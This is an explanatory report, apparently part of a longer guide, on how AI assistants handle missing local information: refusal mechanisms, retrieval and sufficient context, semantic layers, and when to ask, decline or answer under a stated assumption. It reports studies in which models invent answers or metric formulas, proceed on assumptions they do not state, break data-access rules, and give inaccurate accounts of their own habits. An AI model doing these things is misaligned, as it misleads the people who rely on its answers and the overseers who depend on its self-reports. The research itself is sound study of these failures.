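These features influence whether the model answers or refuses. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smallest Gemma 2 model, it refused almost every question, even about famous people. When they removed that feature's influence, it refused far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

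In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusal seems to be the default. A group of "can't answer" features activates whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for familiar names suppress them. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppresses the refusal and the model answers basketball. If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the refusal stays active and the model responds that it can't find a record of him.

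The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the particular fact. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-name features, which suppressed the refusal even though the model didn't have a correct title.

Local terms might cause the same failure. Models have read a great deal about terms like "travel policy", "active customer" and "incident". If such familiar terms suppress the default refusal as Karpathy's name did, the model would answer with common practice, while an unfamiliar term such as "FZ" would leave the refusal in place. This hypothesis fits the mistakes that Wu and Xiao found with familiar words given new meanings, but a model could make those mistakes without any such mechanism.

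There are also reasons to doubt this idea. Ferrando and colleagues studied the names of particular things, and the features they found may not respond to general terms like "active customer". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, strengthening the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, so those features are only part of the mechanism. Claude Opus 4.6 also answered in the "FZ" case instead of refusing, even though the term was unfamiliar.

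Researchers could test this idea by asking a model about a private rule it hasn't been shown, once under a familiar name and once under an invented one. If the idea is right, the familiar name should activate the known-name features more strongly and produce more generic answers. Weakening those features should also make the model more likely to respond that it lacks the document.

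## Looking for the document and judging whether the text found is enough

A model needs Halden's handbook to tell whether the company allows ten working days or thirty, because the model's own confidence can't show which is right. Many company assistants can search the files where the handbook is kept. But a search may return nothing, a page about exceptions that doesn't give the deadline, or a deadline that applied to someone else or in an earlier year.

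### The procedure

Suppose Halden's assistant can search the company's files, and an employee asks how many days she has to file a Tier 2 exception. The assistant should work through four steps.

1. **Search for the term and for the document that would define it.** "Tier 2 exception" finds pages that use the phrase. The deadline may be in a section headed "Time limits" that never repeats it, so the assistant should also look for the exceptions policy itself and for any list of definitions.
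2. **Check that the text applies.** It has to belong to the right organization and unit, and it has to have been in force on the relevant date.
3. **Judge whether the text settles the question.** A page can be about the right subject and still leave out the one detail the employee needs.
4. **Answer from the text, or stop and report the gap.** The report should name what the assistant searched for, what it found and what is still missing.

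The second and third steps are separate because a page can pass either one and fail the other.

| What the search returns | Does it apply? | Does it settle the question? |
|---|---|---|
| A news item asking staff to file exceptions promptly | Yes | No, it gives no deadline |
| A policy from Halden's German subsidiary: twenty days | Not if she works elsewhere | It would if it applied |
| The 2023 handbook: twenty working days | Not if a newer edition has replaced it | It would if it applied |
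| The current handbook: ten working days from the event | Yes | Yes, if she knows the date of the event |

The two pages in the middle are the most dangerous, since each contains a clear number next to the right phrase.

*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito et al., 2026) describes an assistant that searches thoroughly for the relevant document. Hokkaido University Hospital in Sapporo, Japan, has used it since September 2026. The hospital's manuals, fee schedules and clinical guidelines form a tree of 7,954 files. Most are short enough to read in one go, and each folder has an index page that describes its contents. The model searches for exact text. If it finds nothing, it tries other words or starts again from an index page. Its answer includes the path of the file it read, so a doctor can see which manual the answer came from.

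The developers wrote 180 questions and asked each one three times. Kimi K2.6, an open model, got 10.7% right without any documents, 81.3% when software gave it the ten best-matching passages from a single search, and 97.2% when it could search and read for itself. The improvement over a single search came from questions that required filtering or counting, such as listing every classification with a period of 30 days or more, where accuracy rose from 16.7% to 87.8%. One good search may therefore work nearly as well for finding a single deadline. The files were well organized, and a shared drive full of old drafts would be harder to search.

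The hospital's system has a stricter rule for files that users attach. It puts the full text into the visible context, or none of it if the text is too long. The model can process a long file with code, or a second copy of the model can read it and report back. The developers rejected the common alternative of searching the attachment and passing on only the matching parts, because the model might answer as if it had read the whole document.

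Enda and colleagues didn't test this rule separately, but it matters for questions about what a document leaves out. For example, if a model is asked whether Halden's travel policy expires, a missing end date is evidence only if the model has the whole policy. An assistant that has to work from excerpts should at least have a note in its context such as "pages 3 to 5 of 40".

### What counts as sufficient context

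Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) formalize the third step in *Sufficient Context*. They call a context sufficient for a question if some answer to the question would be plausible given what the context contains. A plausible answer is one that could be an answer to that question, so a question about somebody's birthplace needs a location. The context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

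An assistant can use this definition during a conversation because applying it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But a context that contains a wrong answer, such as the outdated handbook page in the table, still counts as sufficient.

The definition also covers ambiguity. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. Similarly, suppose a page at Halden gives "10 days" for Tier 2 exceptions and the employee asks whether the 14th is too late for an event on the 1st. The page is insufficient unless something else in the context shows whether the policy counts weekends.

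To test whether a model could apply the definition, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand. They made the set difficult by including text that was closely related to the question but didn't answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels on 93% of the pairs when its prompt included one worked example, and on 87% without it. Checking only whether the known right answer appeared in the text matched the labels on 81%. With only 115 pairs, the 93% is uncertain by about five points either way, but a developer can evidently automate much of this step.

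The researchers then used the labeller to test models on three sets of public questions. When the context was insufficient, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions that took several steps. Supplying retrieved text also made them abstain less overall. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, both models from 2024. Some of that decline is desirable, because the retrieved text made some questions answerable.

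Models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some were yes-or-no questions that a guess will often get right, and in others the model filled in the missing part from memory. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against always abstaining when the context is insufficient. They combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and had the system abstain when the combined score was low. This raised the share of correct answers among those it gave by 2% to 10%.

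That advice is weaker for questions that depend on local documents or conventions, because a model's confidence may come only from knowing common practice. If the context is labeled insufficient for such a question, the assistant shouldn't answer just because it is confident.

### Removing the one fact that answers the question

In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) tested how models respond when documents cover a subject but lack the needed fact. They split Singapore government guidance into single facts and had a model write a question and answer for each. They filtered out similar questions so that no other entry should give the answer away, then asked each question with its own entry removed, so the correct response was always to abstain.

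GPT-4o answered 331 questions about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving under several system prompts. The basic prompt told it to cite sources and to indicate when it found no relevant information. The conservative one told it to rely strictly on the supplied text and to abstain if the information wasn't there.

| System prompt | Text supplied | Abstained | Answers at least partly correct |
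|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 1.8% | 24.0% |
| Basic | Everything except the missing entry | 26.6% | 26.3% |
| Basic | The five most similar entries | 40.2% | 29.8% |
| Conservative | Everything except the missing entry | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| Conservative | The five most similar entries | 60.7% | 33.1% |

Even in the most cautious setup, GPT-4o answered about four questions in ten without the fact it needed, and two thirds of those answers were mostly incorrect. This result probably fits Halden's situation better than the 35% to 62% that Joren and colleagues found, because the questions were about the rules of one place.

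Supplying text made GPT-4o abstain more here, but made models abstain less in the tests by Joren and colleagues. The prompts may explain the difference, because an instruction to report that no relevant information was found is easier to follow when there is text to check.

Foo and colleagues also tried using a search-enabled Gemini model to catch the wrong answers, but it classified 59% of the mostly incorrect answers as factual, even though they concerned public policy. This kind of checker would probably do even worse on private rules, which it can't look up.

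### Missing text and misleading text

A prompt that tells a model to abstain when its context is insufficient works much better when the text is missing than when it is wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, showed this by giving models the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the "missing" version, all five were related to the question but lacked the answer. In the "misleading" version, one was a genuine passage in which Setiawan had replaced the answer with a wrong one, for example by changing the singer of a song from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The model was supposed to abstain in both cases.

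The three models were explicitly told to abstain if the context lacked enough information. They answered at most 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing. When one passage was misleading, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking the models to reason about sufficiency first lowered this rate of answering only to 37.8%. The instruction covered only insufficient information, and the misleading text contained enough information to answer.

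The models had only 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, so current assistants may do better. But the task would be hard for any model that didn't already know the right singer, since nothing else in the context contradicted the planted name. An outdated handbook page poses the same problem, although its content was once true.

Setiawan also tried having the model abstain when its answer from the passages conflicted with its answer from memory. This cut the rate of answering from misleading text to 13.3%, but it also lost about half of the correct answers the model had been giving from good text. The method would do harm at Halden, where the model's memory suggests thirty days and the handbook gives ten. The model would reject the correct page because Halden's rule is unusual.

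The assistant has to check whether a page applies from details such as its owner, scope and effective date. Retrieval software often passes along a paragraph without the cover page that contains these details. A developer can fix this by attaching the details to every passage, and the assistant can treat a passage without them as unconfirmed.

### When to stop searching

An assistant that finds nothing can always search again. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when it does in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They tested nine models, with and without a search tool, on 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable because the answer is unknown, the premise is false or a detail is missing, as in "What is the capital of Georgia?"

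With search, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while appropriate abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from about 54% to 48%. The paper's figures for these changes, 24.0% and 12.8%, are relative, not percentage points. Most of the fall in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%. On questions with a missing detail, which are the closest to Halden's, abstention by those eight fell from 27.1% to 23.2%.

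When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and leveled off after about seven, but it kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions. In another test, GPT-4o-mini was also less likely to abstain after a run of answerable questions earlier in the conversation. An employee who has just had five good answers from the handbook may therefore be more likely to get an invented answer when the handbook doesn't cover the next question.

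One reason models answer anyway is that documents rarely say when a question has no known answer. For the unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer. Models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all of the documents indicated this, and 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. The researchers didn't assign questions to these groups, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

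This suggests that a company should write down its gaps. A page stating "Halden has no company-wide definition of *active customer*; ask the finance team which one a report uses" would give the assistant something to find, but the search tool has to rank the page highly. When Xie and colleagues added ten made-up documents of this kind for each question, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because they ranked poorly or other documents outnumbered them. Telling six of the models that abstaining was acceptable raised abstention by 10 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

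When an assistant searches a company's files, a sensible rule is to search for the term, search for the document that would define it, look through the relevant index, and then stop if later searches return only pages it has already read. If the document isn't there, more searching will only turn up pages that resemble it. The assistant should say that it couldn't find the document, then ask, decline or answer under a stated assumption.

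### Why a database doesn't define "active customer"

Company metrics are a good test of this procedure because the assistant can have all the data and still lack the metric's definition. To answer "How many active customers do we have?", it typically writes a database query in SQL. It can see the schema, which lists the tables and their columns. These might include a table of customers with sign-up dates and a table of orders with dates and amounts.

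The schema shows the assistant how to find the date of each customer's last order, but not how recent that order must be for the customer to count as "active", or whether a refunded order counts. Even a column called "is_active" might only record whether the customer's login works. The query will return a number whichever meaning the assistant picks.

A semantic layer supplies the missing definitions. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes it as a formal mapping from business concepts and metrics to the database schema. The layer can be a document that the model reads or software that turns approved definitions into queries.

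In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) measured how much such a document helps. They wrote 100 questions about a 25-table sample database for a fictional retailer, and later excluded one. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the schema and once with the schema plus a short document of definitions and conventions. The paper gives the document's size as 4 KB, but it also gives its length as 8,969 characters, which is closer to 9 KB.

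| Model | Schema only | Schema and definitions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 17.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 22.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 23.2 points |

The differences between models were not statistically significant in either condition, so switching to another of these models could not replace writing the definitions down. Many of the corrected mistakes involved conventions that no outsider could know. "Sales" without further detail meant online sales. The inventory table contained a snapshot for each day, and models that added the snapshots together got totals about a thousand times too large. "Last quarter" had to mean the last quarter of 2009, when the data ended, and models that counted back from today's date found no data.

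About 30% of the answers were still wrong with the document. Many of the missed questions needed statistics or complicated queries that the document didn't cover. The researchers work for Cube, which sells semantic layers. The analyst who wrote the document knew the dataset, though not the final wording of the questions. The gain might be smaller with a document written by someone who knew less about what the test would cover.

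### Approved definitions and enforced rules

A list of approved definitions also lets an assistant recognize when a metric has no approved definition. In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) built a system around this idea and tested it on 100 questions about a made-up network of car dealers. The system had ten approved metrics, each with a formula and required filters. "Service revenue", for example, covered only completed work for retail customers at active dealers.

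The model must respond with either a query or one of four types of refusal: asking for clarification, or rejecting an undefined metric, an unknown table or metric, or an unsupported way of breaking a metric down. Ordinary code then checks the query against the approved formula, the required filters and the rows the user may see. If the query fails, the model gets a list of the problems and can revise it up to three times.

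Pillai compared GROUND with three simpler setups, all using Claude Opus 4.8. Of the 100 questions, 82 called for a query and 18 for a refusal or a clarifying question.

| What the model was given | Correct figures | Broke access rules | Correct refusal or clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 0% | 78% | 16 of 18 |
| Descriptions of relevant tables | 0% | 53% | 13 of 18 |
| Approved definitions | 50.0% | 35% | 16 of 18 |
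| GROUND | 95.1% | 0% | 17 of 18 |

The two zeros in the first column show that even a good model can fail without local rules. Opus 4.8 wrote working queries from the schema 95% of the time, but its figures were wrong because it had no way to know about the required filters.

GROUND's score of 94.4% in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because it beat the schema-only setup by a single question. It missed only "show margin by dealer", which it rejected as undefined when it should have asked which margin the user meant. One question was also easy, since the model only had to look up "customer lifetime value" in the glossary, which listed it as undefined and included an instruction not to invent a formula.

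For a harder test without that help, Pillai wrote 40 questions about real complaints data from the US road safety agency, with a new set of approved metrics. Sixteen of the questions asked for plausible metrics, such as "injury rate", that were neither approved nor on the undefined list. GROUND ran three times with each of four models. The comparison column averages the two setups that had no approved definitions.

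| Model | Correct refusal or clarification without GROUND | With GROUND | Invented or altered a metric with GROUND | Broke filter or access rules with GROUND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 86% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 84% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 83% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 71% | 4% | 0% |

The rules that code could check held on every model in every run. Every model made mistakes when it had to judge whether a metric was undefined and whether to clarify. When asked about year-over-year change, which had no approved definition, Opus 4.8 invented a formula in all three runs. Developers should therefore replace the model's judgment with code checks wherever possible. For example, code could reject any query that doesn't name the approved metric it uses, although the model could still name the wrong one.

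Pillai found that the model broke access rules in 35% of cases even with perfect definitions, and concludes that the rules have to be enforced. But the model was not given the rules in that setup. GROUND gave the model the rules and also checked its work, and only 9 of the 82 queries needed a revision. Giving the model the rules probably accounts for most of the improvement, with the check accounting for the rest, but no setup supplied the rules without the check, so the two effects can't be separated.

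The evidence is also largely synthetic. The main dataset and its answer key came from the same set of definitions, and Pillai wrote the questions for the real complaints data too. The grading used the same checks as GROUND's revision step, which makes zero violations easier to reach but doesn't reduce the gaps in judgment.

### Definitions that have changed

A company can revise a definition after someone has written a report, saved query or handbook page that depends on it. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who buys something in January and gets a refund in February. One definition subtracts the refund from February's sales, while a revised definition might subtract it from January's. If no customer has had a refund yet, a query written for the old definition gives the right January figure under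 both, so nobody notices that it is out of date.

In a pilot, two small models wrote queries for 24 made-up metrics, and the researchers then revised the definitions. Of the 48 queries, 42 did not match the new definitions. But 34 of those had not matched the old definitions either, because the models had made other mistakes. The revision explains only the other eight failures, where the query matched the old definition.

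In the follow-up study, 63 of the 144 combinations of query and definition that didn't match still produced the correct number on the current data. A spot check against today's figures would therefore miss more than four in ten mismatches. Running each query on eight small invented datasets, chosen to include cases such as a late refund, caught 137 of the 144 and rejected none of the 36 combinations that had matched in every test.

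An older version of a document is sometimes the right one. Zhu and colleagues treat an old definition as valid if the user explicitly asks for it, and they return "unresolved" if the version requested doesn't match the version supplied. The same approach works for written rules. Suppose Halden shortened its Tier 2 deadline from twenty working days to ten on March 1, and an employee asks in March about an event from February. The answer depends on whether the new deadline covers earlier events, so the assistant needs the edition that applied in February and any transition rule in the new one. If it can find only the current page, it should give the effective date and explain that the new deadline may not cover the February event.

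### Putting a glossary in the prompt

Putting every local definition in the system prompt would be simpler than searching. *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at something like this at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company. Its staff write requests such as "find all the WRs against 056-SG2", where WR means "work request". They also talk about "meggering" a motor, which means testing its insulation with a particular brand of instrument.

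Adding definitions to the prompt helped, but the developers couldn't capture every term, and some acronyms had several meanings that only context could distinguish. Too many definitions also distracted the model and made it perform worse. Moving definitions into the descriptions of individual tools reduced the clutter, but the developers then had to repeat the same definition in several places and keep the copies up to date.

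These are practitioners' observations about GPT-4o, and de Costa and colleagues didn't measure the effect of the glossary. Pillai's results suggest that long instructions still cause problems for weaker models. With GROUND's prompt of roughly 10,000 tokens, the share of Llama's queries that ran without an error on the harder questions fell from 95% to 63%, though the stricter rules may have contributed. Rumiantsau and Fokeev used a much shorter document, of about 2,200 tokens, and it helped all three of their models.

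A company with a long glossary could store each definition once and use ordinary software to check the words of every question against the list of defined terms. The software would add only the matching entries to the visible context, including all the meanings of an ambiguous acronym. It would also catch familiar-looking words like "incident" and "active". The assistant would still have to search for terms missing from the list and for rules that aren't definitions, such as the Tier 2 deadline.

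## Choosing between asking, declining and answering with a stated assumption

If a search doesn't find Halden's exceptions policy, the assistant can ask the employee for it, tell her that it can't answer her question about her Tier 2 deadline, or answer thirty days and say that this is an assumption. The best choice depends on how likely the assumption is to be right, how much a mistake would harm her, and whether she can get the policy.

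### Six possible replies

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI agents carry out everyday tasks and uses five labels for what an agent does when it lacks information. The first five rows of the table apply those labels to the Tier 2 question. The last row adds abstention, which has no label of its own in the paper.

| Response | What the employee might read |
|---|---|
| Ask and wait | "Could you paste the Tier 2 section of Halden's exceptions policy? The deadline should be in there, and I can't see it." |
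| Proceed and ask | "Thirty days is common, but companies differ. Could you paste Halden's policy so that I can check?" |
| State the assumption | "Assuming Halden follows common practice, you have thirty days. I haven't seen its policy." |
| Assume silently | "You have thirty days." |
| Leave the point out | "To file a Tier 2 exception, describe what happened, attach your evidence and send the form to the approver." |
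| Abstain | "I can't see Halden's policy, so I can't give you the deadline. Whoever approves these exceptions should know it." |

The generic answer relies on an unstated assumption. The problem with the reply that leaves out the deadline is harder to notice, especially if the employee asked several things at once and the rest of the reply looks complete. In this example, that reply also describes a filing procedure the assistant has never seen.

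Declining to answer is much more useful when the assistant also says who would know. The assistant can't see Halden's organization chart, so it should describe that person by role. If it told her to "ask the Compliance Desk," she might look for a department that doesn't exist.

Song and colleagues tested how agents built on 18 models handle missing information in 86 tasks, such as planning a trip, with a language model playing the user. Another model labelled how each agent responded to the first missing fact that could have changed the result. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often made assumptions without saying so. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller who relies on public transport might book a room before discovering the plan's unstated assumption that they had a car.

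Models do not accurately report how they handle missing information. When the researchers gave 14 of the models a questionnaire about their typical behaviour, the models chose "proceeds with flagged assumptions" 62.1% of the time, but in the actual tasks they did this in 35.5% of the cases where information was missing. A developer therefore has to observe what an assistant does instead of relying on its description of itself.

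An instruction in the prompt may not change the habit much either. Song and colleagues told two Gemma 4 models to handle missing information in whichever way they used least. The larger model's use of that response rose from 1.6% to 11.6%, and the smaller model's stayed at 1.6%. By contrast, telling the larger model to decorate its answers with symbols throughout raised the rate of that behaviour from 16.5% to 98.4%. These are fairly small open models, and a model's rarest response is hard to elicit, so stronger models may follow such instructions better. Halden's IT department should still check whether the instruction "ask if you don't have the policy" has any effect.

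### When asking is worth the trouble

A simple calculation can help choose between these replies. Let *p* be the chance that the generic answer matches the local rule, *W* the cost of a wrong answer, and *q* the cost of asking. A generic answer then costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average. If asking always produces the document, the assistant should ask when

(1 − *p*)*W* > *q*

Suppose six in ten companies allow thirty days, so *p* is 0.6. The employee loses 10 units if she misses the deadline (*W*) and 1 unit if she has to find the page. Answering has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and asking has a loss of 1, so the assistant should ask. Answering would be better only if *p* were above 0.9. But if Halden readily accepts late forms, *W* might be only 1. The expected loss from answering is then 0.4, less than from asking, so the assistant should give the common rule and state its assumption.

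Asking doesn't always produce the document. The employee might be on her phone, or might not know where Halden keeps its policies. Suppose asking succeeds half the time. When it fails, the assistant has to decline and she has to find a colleague who knows, which adds a loss of 2. The expected loss from asking is then 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. This is still lower than the loss of 4 from a generic answer when mistakes are serious, but it is the same as the loss from declining immediately.

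If asking succeeds with probability *s* and the fallback carries a penalty of *F*, the expected penalty for asking is *q* + (1 − *s*)*F*. This is lower than the penalty for declining immediately only when *q* is less than *sF*. The table keeps *p* at 0.6, *q* at 1 and *F* at 2.

| Situation | Answer "thirty days" | Ask for the policy | Decline and say who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 10, asking always works | 4 | **1** | 2 |
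| *W* = 1, asking always works | **0.4** | 1 | 2 |
| *W* = 10, asking works half the time | 4 | **2** | **2** |
| *W* = 10, asking works a quarter of the time | 4 | 2.5 | **2** |

The assistant can reduce the delay caused by asking if it puts the question and the fallback in one message: "Could you paste the Tier 2 section? If you don't have it, whoever approves exceptions should know the deadline." An employee without the policy can then go straight to the colleague who approves exceptions.

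The second column gives the loss when nobody checks the answer. Stating the assumption lowers that loss if it prompts some people to check. If half the employees check, with a loss of 2 each, and the rest rely on thirty days, the average loss in the first row falls from 4 to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. That's better than assuming silently but worse than asking.

The hardest number to estimate is *p*. The assistant can't use its own confidence, which might be 0.9 even if only six companies in ten have the rule. In that case *p* would be 0.6, exactly the break-even point. Halden's IT department can get a better estimate by having the model answer fifty questions that its handbook covers, without seeing the handbook, and counting how many answers match. Deadlines and definitions will probably have different rates, so the department should count them separately.

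*W* also depends on which way the answer is wrong. An employee who is told "ten days" when the rule is thirty files early and loses little, but if she is told "thirty" when the rule is ten, she may lose her exception. Even without knowing the deadline, the assistant can reduce the damage by saying, "Some companies allow only a few days, so file as soon as you can." Some questions, such as which of Halden's pillars covers supplier risk, have no such safe advice because no answer is roughly right under every framework.

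### What makes a question useful

The value of a clarifying question depends on the answers it is likely to get. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, expressed this as a formula for ranking questions that readers might ask under a post on a technical help forum:

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × usefulness of the post with that answer added

The sum is over the possible answers. In the paper's example, someone needs help installing a program on Ubuntu, an operating system, and doesn't mention the version. Asking which version they have is worthwhile. The answer to a question about their wifi card wouldn't matter. If asked whether they have one exact version on one kind of processor, they would probably say "no", which leaves nearly every possibility open.

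Questions to the Halden employee can fail in similar ways. "Which company do you work for?" is easy to answer, but the name won't help if the policy is private. "Does the deadline count calendar days or working days?" matters, but she probably doesn't know. "Could you paste the Tier 2 section?" is relevant, and she can answer it if she has access to the policy.

Other well-known work on clarification mostly concerns ambiguity. *AmbigQA* (Min et al., 2020) had systems find all the plausible answers to an ambiguous question and rewrite the question to fit each one. This is a good model for a conditional answer when the possibilities are public and few. If somebody asks how to limit a child's tablet use, for example, the assistant can give instructions for several kinds of tablet, but it can't cover every deadline Halden might have chosen.

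*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can recognize ambiguous requests and write good clarifying questions. Models at the time did poorly at both, and asking them to reason first helped only slightly. Neither skill would be enough for the Tier 2 question, which needs a document.

Location is a much easier detail to ask for, because nearly everyone can give it in a second, and it determines which public laws apply. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has users select their location when they pose a legal question, then identifies other missing facts and asks about them in multiple-choice form. In a blind comparison, 100 users gave it 4.8 out of 5 for accuracy, against 3.8 for the best of three other systems, and 90% preferred it. The accuracy scores are users' impressions, and the comparison doesn't show how much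 the location question contributed.

Multiple choice would be a mistake for the Tier 2 deadline. If the assistant offered "10, 15 or 30 days", the employee might pick the one that sounded familiar. A better reply would be:

"I need Halden's exceptions policy to give you the deadline, because companies set their own. Could you paste the Tier 2 section or send a photo of it? It would also help to write down the date of the event now, since the deadline may run from then."

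This reply names the missing item, so she knows what to look for, whereas "Could you give me more context?" would leave her guessing. From the reason, she can tell that she can't rely on a friend's answer from another company. She can respond without typing out the policy or interpreting it, and she has something useful to do even if she never finds the page.

The assistant also asks for the page rather than the number. Asking "How long does Halden allow?" would invite her to answer from memory, and the assistant might then repeat her guess as if it were the rule.

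### One person, many waiting agents

In a chat, the employee is already reading the reply, so answering a question may take her only a minute. Questions are a bigger burden when agents work in the background and several of them need the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this situation.

Each agent in the model lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can either search existing records for it or do work that doesn't need it, and can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model includes penalties for delay, each search, the interruption a question causes, and the time spent answering.

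An agent with nothing else to do should search until a set number of searches have failed, then ask. In one example, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it's there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, but after three failures the next has only about 8%. The agent should ask immediately if an interruption is no more than 1.5 times as bad as a period of delay, but only after three failed searches if it is eight times as bad.

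Wang and colleagues prove that an agent should sometimes ask sooner when it has other work to do. The agent can continue that work while the person looks for the answer, so it loses little time by waiting, whereas searching would take time away from the work. In one of their examples, adding a single unit of other work changes the agent's best first move from searching to asking, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

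At Halden, an assistant helping to write an exception request should therefore ask the employee for the policy at the start and draft the description of the event while she looks for it. If she has asked only for the deadline, the assistant has nothing to draft while it waits.

In the model, giving each agent its own fixed threshold for asking also isn't ideal, because the cost of a question, *q*, depends on who else is waiting. Suppose task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because A may then not need the person at all.

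The researchers designed a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. On 864 made-up cases with three or four tasks, its penalty was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for deciding when to ask. However, the method assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the agents know how likely the records are to contain the answer. An employee who has never read the exceptions policy can't be relied on to answer correctly, so the results are better evidence about when to ask than about whether asking will work.

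### Experiments in which agents asked questions

Two experiments from October 2026 tested whether asking improves results, and they point in different directions.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine models as agents on web browser tasks, such as booking a stay or comparing products. Another model, GPT-5.6-terra, played users of different ages and levels of expertise. It rewrote each task in the user's words, sometimes leaving out requirements, and answered the agent's questions. On average, the agents met 69% of the requirements when given the original instructions but only 44% when given the rewritten ones.

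The agents seldom asked about the gaps when the task was to find information. GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23.0% of those runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while the other seven models asked in less than 5%. Agents asked more often when the task involved an action, from 2.8% of runs for Grok 4.6 to 53.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Many of these questions seem to have been requests for confirmation, since agents asked in 78% of the runs where the user wanted to review something first but in only 16% of those where the user told them to act.

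Across all models, the agents asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

The researchers then forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. On the rewritten requests, its score went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On action tasks with complete original instructions, the score fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. Five runs that had passed now failed, and one that had failed now passed.

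The simulated users' answers explain much of this. In the main experiment, 78% of their answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one typical failure, an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026. The website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. With the original instructions, the agent asked no questions and passed.

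Real people might make up fewer answers, so this isn't strong evidence against asking them. It does show what can happen when an agent asks someone who answers without knowing. An employee who half remembers a deadline could do the same, which is another reason to ask her for the page.

Missing information also wasn't the main problem in these tasks. Of the runs that scored lower than with the original instructions, only 17.1% did so purely because of requirements the user never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent acted on something the user had mentioned but still got a requirement wrong, and even perfect questions would have left most of those mistakes in place.

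Asking helped much more in database work. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on requests that lacked details needed to write the right query, such as how to rank a list of products. On one set of 171 requests, it got 22.8% right without a chance to ask, and 74.3% right when it could explore the database and question a simulated user.

Accuracy rose from 64.9% when the model was told to ask two questions to 88.9% when it was told to ask ten, but the later questions were less useful. With a target of ten, an average of 2.9 questions per request were about details that weren't critical, and the user had no answer to another 1.8. Ten questions would be far too many for an employee who wants one number.

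The study also measured how often a right answer depended on a guess. The researchers had marked the details in each request that the agent needed to clarify. In the table, an answer counts as fully clarified only if the agent asked about every marked detail.

| How the agent managed its questions | Questions asked | Right answers | Right and fully clarified | Right with a silent assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
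| Decided freely | 2.3 | 74.3% | 33.9% | 40.4% |
| Planned its questions in advance | 3.3 | 79.5% | 42.1% | 37.4% |
| Had to clear a list of questions | 4.2 | 81.3% | 49.1% | 32.2% |

When the agent could choose whether to ask, more than half of its right answers depended on guessing at least one detail it hadn't asked about. A grader who checked only the final answer would count these as successes, even though the same guess would be wrong for a user who meant something else.

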